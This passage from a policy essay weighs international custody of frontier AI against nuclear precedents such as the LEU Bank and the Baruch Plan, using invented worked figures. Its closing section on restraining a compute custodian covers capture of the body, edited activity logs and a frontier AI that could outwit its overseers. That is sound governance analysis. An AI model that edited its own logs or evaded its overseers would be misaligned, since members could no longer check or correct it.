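−100(1 − *p*) > 70(1 − *p*) − 40

so 170(1 − *p*) < 40, and *p* must exceed 13/17, or about 76 per cent.

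These are the probabilities that access continues for the whole period. If the period is four years and each year carries the same independent risk of a cut-off, a 43 per cent chance overall corresponds to about 81 per cent a year, and 76 per cent corresponds to between 93 and 94 per cent a year. After June 2026, a European government might well put the chance of another serious cut-off in a given year above 6 or 7 per cent. But an 18-day interruption does far less harm than a permanent one, so this calculation should count only long interruptions.

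Since the value of access cancels out, a better foreign model does not by itself make a government less willing to build. It can have the opposite effect, because the country comes to rely on the model more and so has more to lose. What matters is the cost of building, the value of the substitute during a cut-off, and the damage a cut-off would do without one. Changing these assumptions moves the threshold a long way:

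| Assumption changed | Access needed if a cut-off leaves 0 | Access needed if a cut-off costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 76% |
| The project has an even chance of failing | Building never pays | 53% |
| The custodian improves the outcome of a cut-off by 30 | Building never pays | 71% |
| A state that builds loses foreign access | 30% | 65% |
| Foreign AI cuts the cost of building to 30 | 57% | 82% |

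The risk in the row on failure probably explains much of what governments are doing now. Middle powers have tried for years to get close to the frontier without success, so a finance minister has good reason to doubt that $500 billion would buy a substitute worth 70.

The custodian could influence the decision by making a cut-off more bearable, even if no less likely. In the milder case, a fallback worth 30 would make building pointless however likely a cut-off was, because the home-built model would cost 40 and add only 40 during a cut-off. A deposited model running on a small reserve of chips might be worth that much, and open-weight models already provide some of that value for free. In the harsher case, the same fallback lowers the threshold by only about five points, so a government that fears collapse would want far more than a modest reserve before giving up a project it thought would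 work.

The calculation leaves out prestige, industrial policy and military secrecy. A defence ministry may refuse to send its plans to a foreign data centre, however reliable the connection is, and access would then be worth less than 100 to it.

### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

In the analysis so far, the government decides alone and the odds of a cut-off are fixed. In practice, those odds depend on whether the supplier still has a reason to keep its promise after the other state has stopped building its own frontier AI. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a theoretical model from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), addresses this problem.

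The paper models a leader and a laggard racing to develop a powerful technology. Whoever deploys a new discovery gets most of the benefit, but an accident can hurt both. They can sometimes avoid the race through a bargain in which the laggard gives up pursuing one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. No outside authority has to enforce this bargain. The paper's title refers to the nuclear version, in which states that renounced the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

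Paying the laggard to stay out can fail, though it seems simpler. Suppose the laggard is four discoveries behind, the leader makes one discovery a year, and a rival eight behind has no hope of catching up. The leader pays every year and the laggard does no research. After four years the laggard is eight behind, and the leader can stop paying because the laggard can no longer catch up. Foreseeing this, the laggard would restart its research in the third year, while it was seven behind and still had a chance. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying before then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment does no better, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research.

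Sharing discoveries avoids this problem. If the leader shares one older discovery each year, the laggard stays four behind instead of falling eight behind. The leader knows that the laggard could go back to racing in any year. *The IAEA Solution* finds that because sharing preserves this threat, such bargains can hold where a promise of payment would not be credible.

When the prize for winning is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is just behind may prefer its chance of winning to any offer. If the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader loses interest in sharing because it has little to gain.

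Europe and Japan may be too far behind the United States to be offered guaranteed access in exchange for not building their own frontier AI, while China may be close enough to refuse such a bargain. A frontier project like Leicht's would narrow the coalition's gap with the United States, and so might produce an offer that makes the project unnecessary. But a government that wants the offer has to start building, or at least look as if it will, and by then it has hired engineers and promised jobs, which makes the project harder to abandon.

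Neither side needs to watch the other perfectly. A laggard could do some research in secret, but a small hidden effort would be unlikely to overtake the leader, and if caught, the laggard would lose everything the leader shares. A large effort would need enough chips and electricity for others to notice. A leader could hide a discovery, but would then struggle to sell products based on it. A custodian that counted chips and checked for very large training runs might therefore provide enough monitoring, even if it could not tell what every user was computing.

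The model shows that such a bargain can exist under certain assumptions, but not that governments would find it. Real negotiations would also involve more than two governments.

### Does revocable access keep the threat alive?

The bargain holds because the leader shares knowledge, which it can't take back. Most of what an AI custodian could offer is access that the supplier can cut off, such as the use of an AI model over the internet. While a state relies on that access, its own engineers may leave or fall out of practice, and the gap between what it could build and what the leader has built grows every year. In the model of the bargain, such access works like an annual payment, which may be valuable while it lasts but does nothing to make the supplier continue.

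The kinds of custody differ a good deal in this respect:

| What the state receives | What it has left after a cut-off | Could it go back to building? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a foreign model | Past answers and the software built around them | Only from further behind |
| Use of a deposited model | An ageing model, as long as the chips last | Somewhat more easily, with the model's help |
| Computing time that it may use for training | Its own models and experienced staff | Yes, if it can find other chips |
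| Training methods, passed on after a delay | The methods | Yes, from about the same distance behind |

A deposited model is in between. It can help write code and run experiments, which would speed a state's return to developing its own frontier AI, but the file does not contain instructions for training its successor. Regular deposits would come closer to sharing knowledge. If the supplier handed over each model a year after release, the state's fallback would improve at about the leader's pace.

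This creates a conflict for a custodian, because the more completely a state dismantles its own AI research, the more surely it has kept its promise, but the less the supplier has to fear from breaking the deal. A state that keeps a small developer, a national cluster and a few hundred good researchers reassures Washington less but is more likely to be treated well. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends a sub-frontier developer only as a fallback. Such a developer would also be useful as a threat, although a rather weak one if it were years behind the frontier.

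### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

Scholars draw different conclusions from the nuclear bargain about whether help with a technology encourages restraint. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that states receiving such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. After also studying the cases of India and Pakistan, Fuhrmann concluded that "'Proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist."

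Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help. They linked weapons programmes to its aid with the fuel cycle, the chain of steps that includes enrichment. The GAO, the American government's auditor, had already reported in 2009 that neither the United States nor the IAEA systematically limited the help the programme gave to countries that raised proliferation concerns.

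Fuhrmann's article led to a published exchange with Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). Kroenig's research links proliferation to a narrower category, sensitive assistance, which relates more directly to making bomb material. The difference matters for a fuel bank because it supplies fuel without teaching recipients how to make it.

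Some of the link that Fuhrmann found could also arise because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to sign cooperation agreements, which bring them training and equipment. A statistical study can only partly correct for intentions that governments hide.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than other states to seek nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did seek them. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks two political effects offset this. Foreign intelligence agencies watch the programme closely, since it involves visible sites and regular purchases abroad. A country with reactors also has more to lose from sanctions, because its suppliers could withdraw.

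Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often have subtly but seriously held back developing countries' ability to build weapons. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, used data from 1945 to 2012 to compare ways of persuading states to abandon weapons programmes they had already begun. Offers of lasting cooperation were the most likely to succeed, though they did not always work.

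These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which transferred skills that make a weapon easier to build. Miller looked at power programmes, which also make states dependent on suppliers and so give them more to lose by trying to build one. For AI, that suggests a custodian should be more cautious about teaching states to train models than about letting them use one. The model of sharing for restraint implies the opposite, because the recipient's skills are what make the supplier keep its promises.

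Miller's point about sanctions also applies to AI. A state whose hospitals relied on a custodian's models would think hard before breaking a promise not to train its own. But Canada, Japan and the European Union say they want to escape the threat of being cut off. A supplier's ability to withdraw access helps hold a state to its promise once it is dependent, but also gives it a good reason to avoid becoming dependent.

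### Why the LEU Bank tells us little

The LEU Bank's backers hoped that fuel guarantees would make national enrichment less attractive, but the bank's record provides almost no evidence on whether they do. No state is known to have bought from it, and its safeguards conditions do not require a buyer to give up enrichment, so there is no known case of a government choosing between the bank and an enrichment plant.

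The absence of new enrichment plants would not be strong evidence that the bank works either. Suppose that without the bank, one more state would begin enriching every ten years on average, at random times. Even if the bank had no effect, there would be about a 50 per cent chance of seeing no new enricher in the seven years since it was filled. A good test would need several decades, or many more states close to deciding whether to enrich. Enrichment is also expensive, and most countries with a few reactors would have bought their fuel abroad anyway.

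Some governments have formally given up making nuclear fuel, but in return for something other than guaranteed access to it. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* discusses the agreement that the United States completed with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and a later one with Taiwan. Both partners renounced fuel-making as a condition of American nuclear cooperation. The Emirates did so a decade before the LEU Bank held any uranium. They gained a full civilian nuclear relationship with a country whose friendship they valued for other reasons, which is much more than access to emergency fuel.

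Few other states have accepted these terms, and the US government was uneasy about asking for them. American officials had come to call them the "Gold Standard". Soon after news of the Taiwan agreement, Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told a conference that she didn't like the phrase because it made the department's other nuclear agreements sound inadequate.

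The objections that developing countries raised in 2010 help explain the unease. They feared for their right to enrich uranium, even though the LEU Bank did not ask them to give it up. An AI custodian that asked states to give up the right to train frontier models would face a stronger objection, because the countries offering access would be keeping that right themselves.

### Access in return for restraint

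Several AI proposals involve offering countries access or other benefits. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe adapts Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. Belfield makes access to advanced chips a main incentive for joining the institutions he proposes. A 2025 GovAI report on international benefit-sharing considers what leaders might offer: resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, or a share of the proceeds.

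The worked example shows why it can help to make access conditional on a state not building its own model. Without that condition, a state can build a model and still use the foreign one, so it loses only the money it spends on building. If building means losing foreign access, the threshold for giving up building falls from 43 to 30 per cent in the milder case and from 76 to 65 per cent in the harsher one. A conditional guarantee could therefore persuade some governments that the LEU Bank's terms would not. But a state that was going to build regardless would stay out, and the custodian would no longer be able to see its work.

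If a leader in AI promised other states an annual share of its profits, it would have less reason to keep paying as it pulled ahead. An offer of chips would be more believable, because a state that received them would keep some ability to train AI for several years. That ability would also make it harder to check that the state was not building its own frontier AI.

Washington may already be moving towards setting its own conditions. It leads Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about the agreement, which Brookings also describes. The letter would bar signatories from belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording does not mention China and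 could cover an independent project by American allies, such as the one that Abecassis and colleagues propose for bridge powers. The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it. If it were sent, Washington would be demanding restraint from allies without guaranteeing them access in return.

Brookings prefers a different exchange for its own coalition. Members would get access in proportion to the money, data, energy or technology they contributed. They would remain free to run national projects and deal with American or Chinese firms. That would suit governments that want control, but it would not reduce the number of frontier developers.

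Any agreement would also have to define what a state was giving up. A ban on all AI training would go too far, since it would stop a hospital from adapting a model to its own records. A limit on the size of training runs is more sensible, but it could cover projects that their owners don't think of as frontier AI. If Noetra's 27,500 chips were only as fast as the older H100, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 13 months, enough to need approval under "Intelsat for AGI". Its newer chips would take less time. Japan would therefore be asked to put its robotics programme under international control, and its car makers would probably object.

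### When access helps a state to build

Fuhrmann's warning about harmless assistance also applies to AI, because a frontier model is one of the best tools for building another. It can write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work at a frontier developer by 2027. He lists access to foreign agents among his project's hardest early problems, and would pay $3 billion for 18 months of it. That is less than 1 per cent of his budget, but without the access, research would be much slower until the project had its own agents.

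Guaranteed access to such a model might therefore help members build the rival models that the custodian was meant to make unnecessary. If this help cut the cost of building from 40 to 30, access would have to be 57 per cent reliable, rather than 43, to dissuade a state in the milder case, and 82 per cent reliable in the harsher one. Members could also train their own models to imitate the answers of the custodian's model, which is cheaper still and requires no permission.

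The custodian could forbid members from using its models to develop their own frontier AI. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models. But code for a weather forecast and code for a new AI model can look much alike, and a government could divide the work into requests that each seem ordinary. A ban on training would be easier to enforce than a ban on research, so the custodian might let members ask a model anything about machine learning and use chip counts to check whether they were acting on the answers.

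A state could also make its restraint conditional on access. It would agree not to train models above a certain size while the custodian could serve it, and the agreement would lapse if a supplier's government cut off the service for more than, say, 60 days. In the meantime, the state would keep its researchers and a working cluster for smaller models, so the supplier would know that a long cut-off would restart the project that access was meant to prevent. The threat would work only if the state could still build a model worth having, so this arrangement would help the European Union or Japan much more than a country that could never have built a frontier model.

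## Would the leading powers hand over frontier AI, and would concentrating it be safe?

A supply guarantee can run on donations. The LEU Bank's backers gave money and kept their enrichment plants, and an AI custodian could likewise begin with some rented chips and a deposited model. A custodian meant to keep frontier AI out of use, or to be its only developer, would need much more than donations, because it can't do either while American and Chinese companies go on building frontier AI.

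The United States would have to give up its lead. According to Abecassis and colleagues, it has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, and China has 15 per cent. China would give up its chance of catching up and would have much less reason to develop its own advanced chips. AI companies would lose the models that investors are paying for. The closest precedent is from 1946, when the United States offered to put a technology that only it possessed under international control.

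### What Washington offered in 1946

The offer grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which would have given a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Governments could still have run power stations under its licence. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this plan became official American policy and then failed within a year.

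Much of the dispute was about the order in which each side would give things up. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the United States would transfer its plants and materials in stages and its bombs last, with no deadline to stop making more bombs. President Harry Truman then put Bernard Baruch, a financier, in charge of the negotiations, and Baruch made the terms harder for Moscow to accept. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage. It also removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack.

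Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey, having learned a great deal and given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that the plan required them to give up both at once. Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which every state would destroy its bombs, which only the United States then had, within three months of the treaty taking effect.

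Stalin would probably have refused every version, since he had committed the Soviet Union to its own bomb after August 1945. But the Soviet objections were reasonable. Inspectors who mapped Soviet plants would also have mapped targets for an American strike. Openness threatened the regime, and the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling body would in practice be American. Support in Washington was also weak. Many officials expected to keep the monopoly for years and wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army.

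Transferring chips would raise the same problem of order. Suppose every country moves its AI compute into a common pool at the same rate, but the arrangement collapses halfway and each host seizes the machines on its soil. The pool then holds half of the world's compute. Outside it, the United States still has 37.5 per cent and China has 7.5 per cent.

| Where the pool is | United States after the collapse | China after the collapse | Ratio |
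|---|---|---|---|
| All in the United States | 87.5% | 7.5% | Nearly 12 to 1 |
| Five-sixths in the United States, one-sixth in China | 79.2% | 15.8% | 5 to 1 |
| Half in each | 62.5% | 32.5% | About 2 to 1 |
| All in a neutral country | 37.5% | 7.5% | 5 to 1, but the host has 50% |

The United States has a 5 to 1 advantage over China today. If the authority collapsed and host countries seized the machines on their soil, a single site in the United States would more than double that advantage, while an even split between the two countries would eliminate most of it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report called for a "strategic balance" of facilities among nations so that no member would be exposed if the authority broke down. Dividing the pool in proportion to what the two countries have now would preserve the ratio, but China would have to accept permanent inferiority. A seizure would yield less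 than these figures suggest, because departing staff could disable the machines, but both governments would still negotiate with a collapse in mind.

### Owners who are not governments

Truman could offer the atomic plants because the government had paid for and controlled them. Frontier AI belongs mostly to companies. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Buying both companies at those valuations would cost nearly seven times what Leicht thinks a new frontier project would need, and it would not include Google or Meta.

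Belfield considers a full state takeover very unlikely. The government would have to pay the market price or expropriate the owners, who would fight it in court and in Congress. The main law available, the Defense Production Act, is better suited to making companies fill government orders first than to taking them over. Technology companies also made up around a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index in 2024, when Belfield was writing, so a clumsy seizure could hurt many voters' savings.

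The June order showed that Washington can stop a company's service within hours. But Anthropic kept the weights and the engineers who knew how to train the next model. An international custodian would need both, but engineers can resign. China's leading developers also include private companies, and some have already published weights that no government can recall.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences from 1946 that make a handover harder. Atomic energy had no customers then, whereas AI is already used across the economy. A state that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being worth having.

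They still draw some lessons from the episode. Radical plans can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics seems to have failed. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went from hawkish to cooperative in 1945 after he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. Support for such plans can also vanish quickly, and domestic disputes weaken it. The scientists who wanted international control spent much of 1946 lobbying over who would run the American programme.

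The Acheson–Lilienthal planners hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, so that it would run a power station but not readily make a bomb. Other scientists attacked the idea as soon as the report came out, and it never worked as well as the planners had hoped. A plan to hand out model weights with safeguards trained into them would rely on a similar technical fix, and it is less likely to work because users can remove those safeguards cheaply.

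Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have saved the 1946 talks, because there were too many obstacles. Monitoring close enough to reassure one side would have exposed the other to attack. They suggest that a deal would have been easier between equally strong powers. In that respect, conditions look somewhat better now than in 1946, because China has capable models, while the Soviet Union had no bomb. They also caution that this is a single case, so the reasons the talks failed are stronger evidence than the failure itself.

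### Where the two governments stand

Neither government is offering to hand over anything. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Basu describes the accord as a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Mascellino (2026) also reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

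The US government responded to a run of safety failures by leaving the models with their owners and asking the companies to monitor themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The accord followed a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping. The White House fact sheet announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it beside the Chinese State Council's version, which is almost the same but uses "AI" where the American text uses "SI". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports the same two commitments in *Urgent* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News'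 *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article from a small news site, quotes Trump as wanting to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and Xi as wanting AI to stay "under human control". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries had launched the AI dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

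Between the summit and that announcement, Beijing moved to keep more of its technology at home. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and exempts technology already public. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

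If the draft takes effect, a Chinese company could sell a custodian answers from a restricted model but might need a licence to deposit the weights. That would suit a supply guarantee based on usage rights but obstruct one based on deposits. An incident channel could help any custodian, because a government that discovered a theft of weights would have somebody to call. But such a channel falls far short of shared ownership, and the leading powers are further from that than they were with atomic energy in December 1945, when Moscow at least agreed to a United Nations commission on controlling it.

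### One project or several

If the two powers changed their minds, whether one project would be safer than several would depend a good deal on what might go wrong. Some disasters would happen if any one project failed, and others only if all of them did. The invented figures below compare five projects with one, assuming that the five succeed or fail independently.

| Event during a year | Chance at each project | With five projects | With one |
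|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights of at least one frontier model | 10% | 41% | 10% |
| Attacks put every frontier site out of action | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| At least one team finds a hidden flaw in a method they all use | 30% | 83% | 30% |

The risk of theft is the best argument for keeping model weights at a single site. A thief needs only one copy, so each extra site adds a chance of failure, and a custodian with one site can spend its whole security budget there. A single site would attract more spies than any of the five sites in this example, but they would have to be about four times as likely to succeed there before the single site became the worse choice.

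A sole developer would also face less pressure to race. A company that spends another month testing a model may lose customers to a competitor, and Belfield adds that companies have limited cash and would not bear all the harm they might do. A sole developer could take the extra month without losing customers to a rival. It could also pause with one decision, while five companies would each have to trust the other four to stop. These benefits disappear if a secret project evades the ban on outside development, because the custodian would then be racing a rival that had no inspectors and had done less testing.

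The other two rows favour several projects. If all frontier work took place at a single site, a fire, a cyberattack or a missile could stop it, including work on defences that everyone needed. Safety research also benefits from disagreement, and Belfield worries that a central project would push everyone towards the same approach to training, with unintended consequences. Secrecy would make this worse. Belfield blames it in part for Cold War scares such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. A custodian could restore some variety of approach by funding rival teams inside the site and letting outside researchers test its models, though every visitor would add to the risk of theft.

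The risk of capture is harder to put in a table. With five equal projects, somebody who took over one would still face the other four, a check that disappears if there is only one developer. But if one of the five were far ahead, capturing it might be enough to overcome the rest. Slow decisions are a more ordinary problem. Anthropic built a new filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks, and a body that had to consult dozens of governments might take longer.

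The largest training runs can be concentrated without also concentrating safety research. On balance, the case for concentrating the training runs is fairly strong if governments can enforce the ban, but the case for concentrating safety research is weak.

### Belfield's ranking

Belfield ranks three possible Western projects on seven qualities.

| Project | First place | Second place | Last place |
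|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Feasibility | Peace, avoiding a race, resistance to misuse | Safety, security, legitimacy |
| One national project | Security | Feasibility, safety, legitimacy | Peace, avoiding a race, resistance to misuse |
| US-led allied project | Peace, avoiding a race, resistance to misuse, safety, legitimacy | Security | Feasibility |

Belfield doesn't add up the ranks, with good reason, since ranks don't show how large the gaps are and several rows depend on the same few assumptions. Counting 1 for first and 3 for last, the allied project would win easily with the lowest total, 10, and the other two would tie at 16. But it comes first on safety, peace and misuse largely because more governments would be watching it. If those governments could not see much, its scores on all three would fall.

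The allies might not see much inside a project that the United States would host, guard and control. But an American president who wanted to misuse the system would have to get past more people than in a purely national project. The allied project therefore probably deserves the better rank on misuse, though by a smaller margin than the gap between first and last suggests.

The top score for peace is more doubtful. Belfield argues that an adversary would fear a surprise attack less, because the United States could not easily persuade its allies and several companies to join one in secret. That seems right, but Belfield also counts the project's clear lead over everyone else as an advantage, because it would leave time for testing. That lead would frighten China. It would face the United States together with the countries that make the world's best chips and chipmaking machines, and Belfield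 acknowledges that it might feel threatened and respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, blockades or worse. Competing private companies might alarm China less, because none of them commands an army.

Belfield ranks the allied project between the other two on security, and concedes that each new partner gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the wartime bomb project, was a British citizen. An allied project would be more secure than a private one only if government vetting made up for the larger number of people and countries involved.

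Feasibility is the chance of getting any of the other benefits, so it should not be listed alongside them. An allied project with a 1 in 20 chance of existing does little good by being the most legitimate. Funding the project in stages, as Belfield suggests, makes the first stage easier without making the last one likely. The comparison also leaves out a joint project with China and the halt that Scher and colleagues want. A custodian meant for the whole world would have to score well against those too.

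### Restraining the custodian

The planned International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would hold most of the world's frontier compute, so its designers had to consider what would happen if someone captured it. They would restrict the organisation's own use of advanced AI to developing safe systems, strengthening defences against attack and a few other time-limited purposes. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, a parliament could dismiss the executive, and national authorities would watch its work.

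The organisation's intentions would be hard to police, because an AI model has to look for flaws in software whether it is defending the software or preparing an attack. Inspectors could watch the organisation find flaws and still not know whether it meant to repair them. A rule that it must report every flaw to the software's owner within days would be easier to check than a rule about intentions. The inspectors would also need their own copies of the activity logs, because a captured organisation could edit the originals.

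The plan deals with slow decisions by giving the executive wide powers at the start, on the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, the 1950s body that put its members' coal and steel industries under a common authority. This would let the organisation act faster when its overseers had the least experience of restraining it. The coal and steel authority also posed less risk, because control of those industries could not have helped it outwit its members, as control of frontier AI might.

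The most useful check is the power of a large minority of members to pause AI progress even if the organisation wants to continue. It works only if members learn of the danger early enough and can shut off the machines without help from the people who run them.

The organisation would put its computing sites in remote places so that, as a last resort, a state with the means could destroy them with few civilian deaths. Supporters can say that this check doesn't depend on the organisation's honesty or on anyone's vote. They can also point out that missiles can already reach ordinary data centres, many of them near cities, so remote sites would at least reduce the deaths from an attack.

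The objection is that a site built to be easily destroyed invites the attack it is supposed to deter. Events in the 1940s partly support this. Several American generals favoured striking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why no strike came, including a public tired of war, the danger of a Soviet invasion of Europe, a small American arsenal (13 bombs at the end of 1947) and poor intelligence on where the targets were. A declared site in an empty region would remove the problem of locating the target, and a treaty that accepted strikes in principle would weaken the political obstacles.

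Concentration also increases what an attacker could gain by destroying the shared site. A hidden cluster with 1 per cent of the world's compute would give its owner little advantage while the site was running. But if the site held nearly all the rest, destroying it could make the hidden cluster the most powerful in the world. The cluster's owner would therefore have a motive to accuse the organisation of going rogue, and other governments would have little time to check whether the accusation was true. The host country might treat any strike as an act of war, whatever the treaty called it.

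A strike would destroy chips, but the people who had captured the organisation would still have the model if they had copied the weights elsewhere. Only a few military powers could carry out a strike, so the smaller members could not protect themselves this way.

The remote location is the sensible part of the idea, because it would limit deaths in a war or an accident. The treaty could let members cut the site's electricity from outside instead of recognising anyone's right to attack it. The organisation's staff would be unable to override the cutoff equipment, and inspectors would test it every year.
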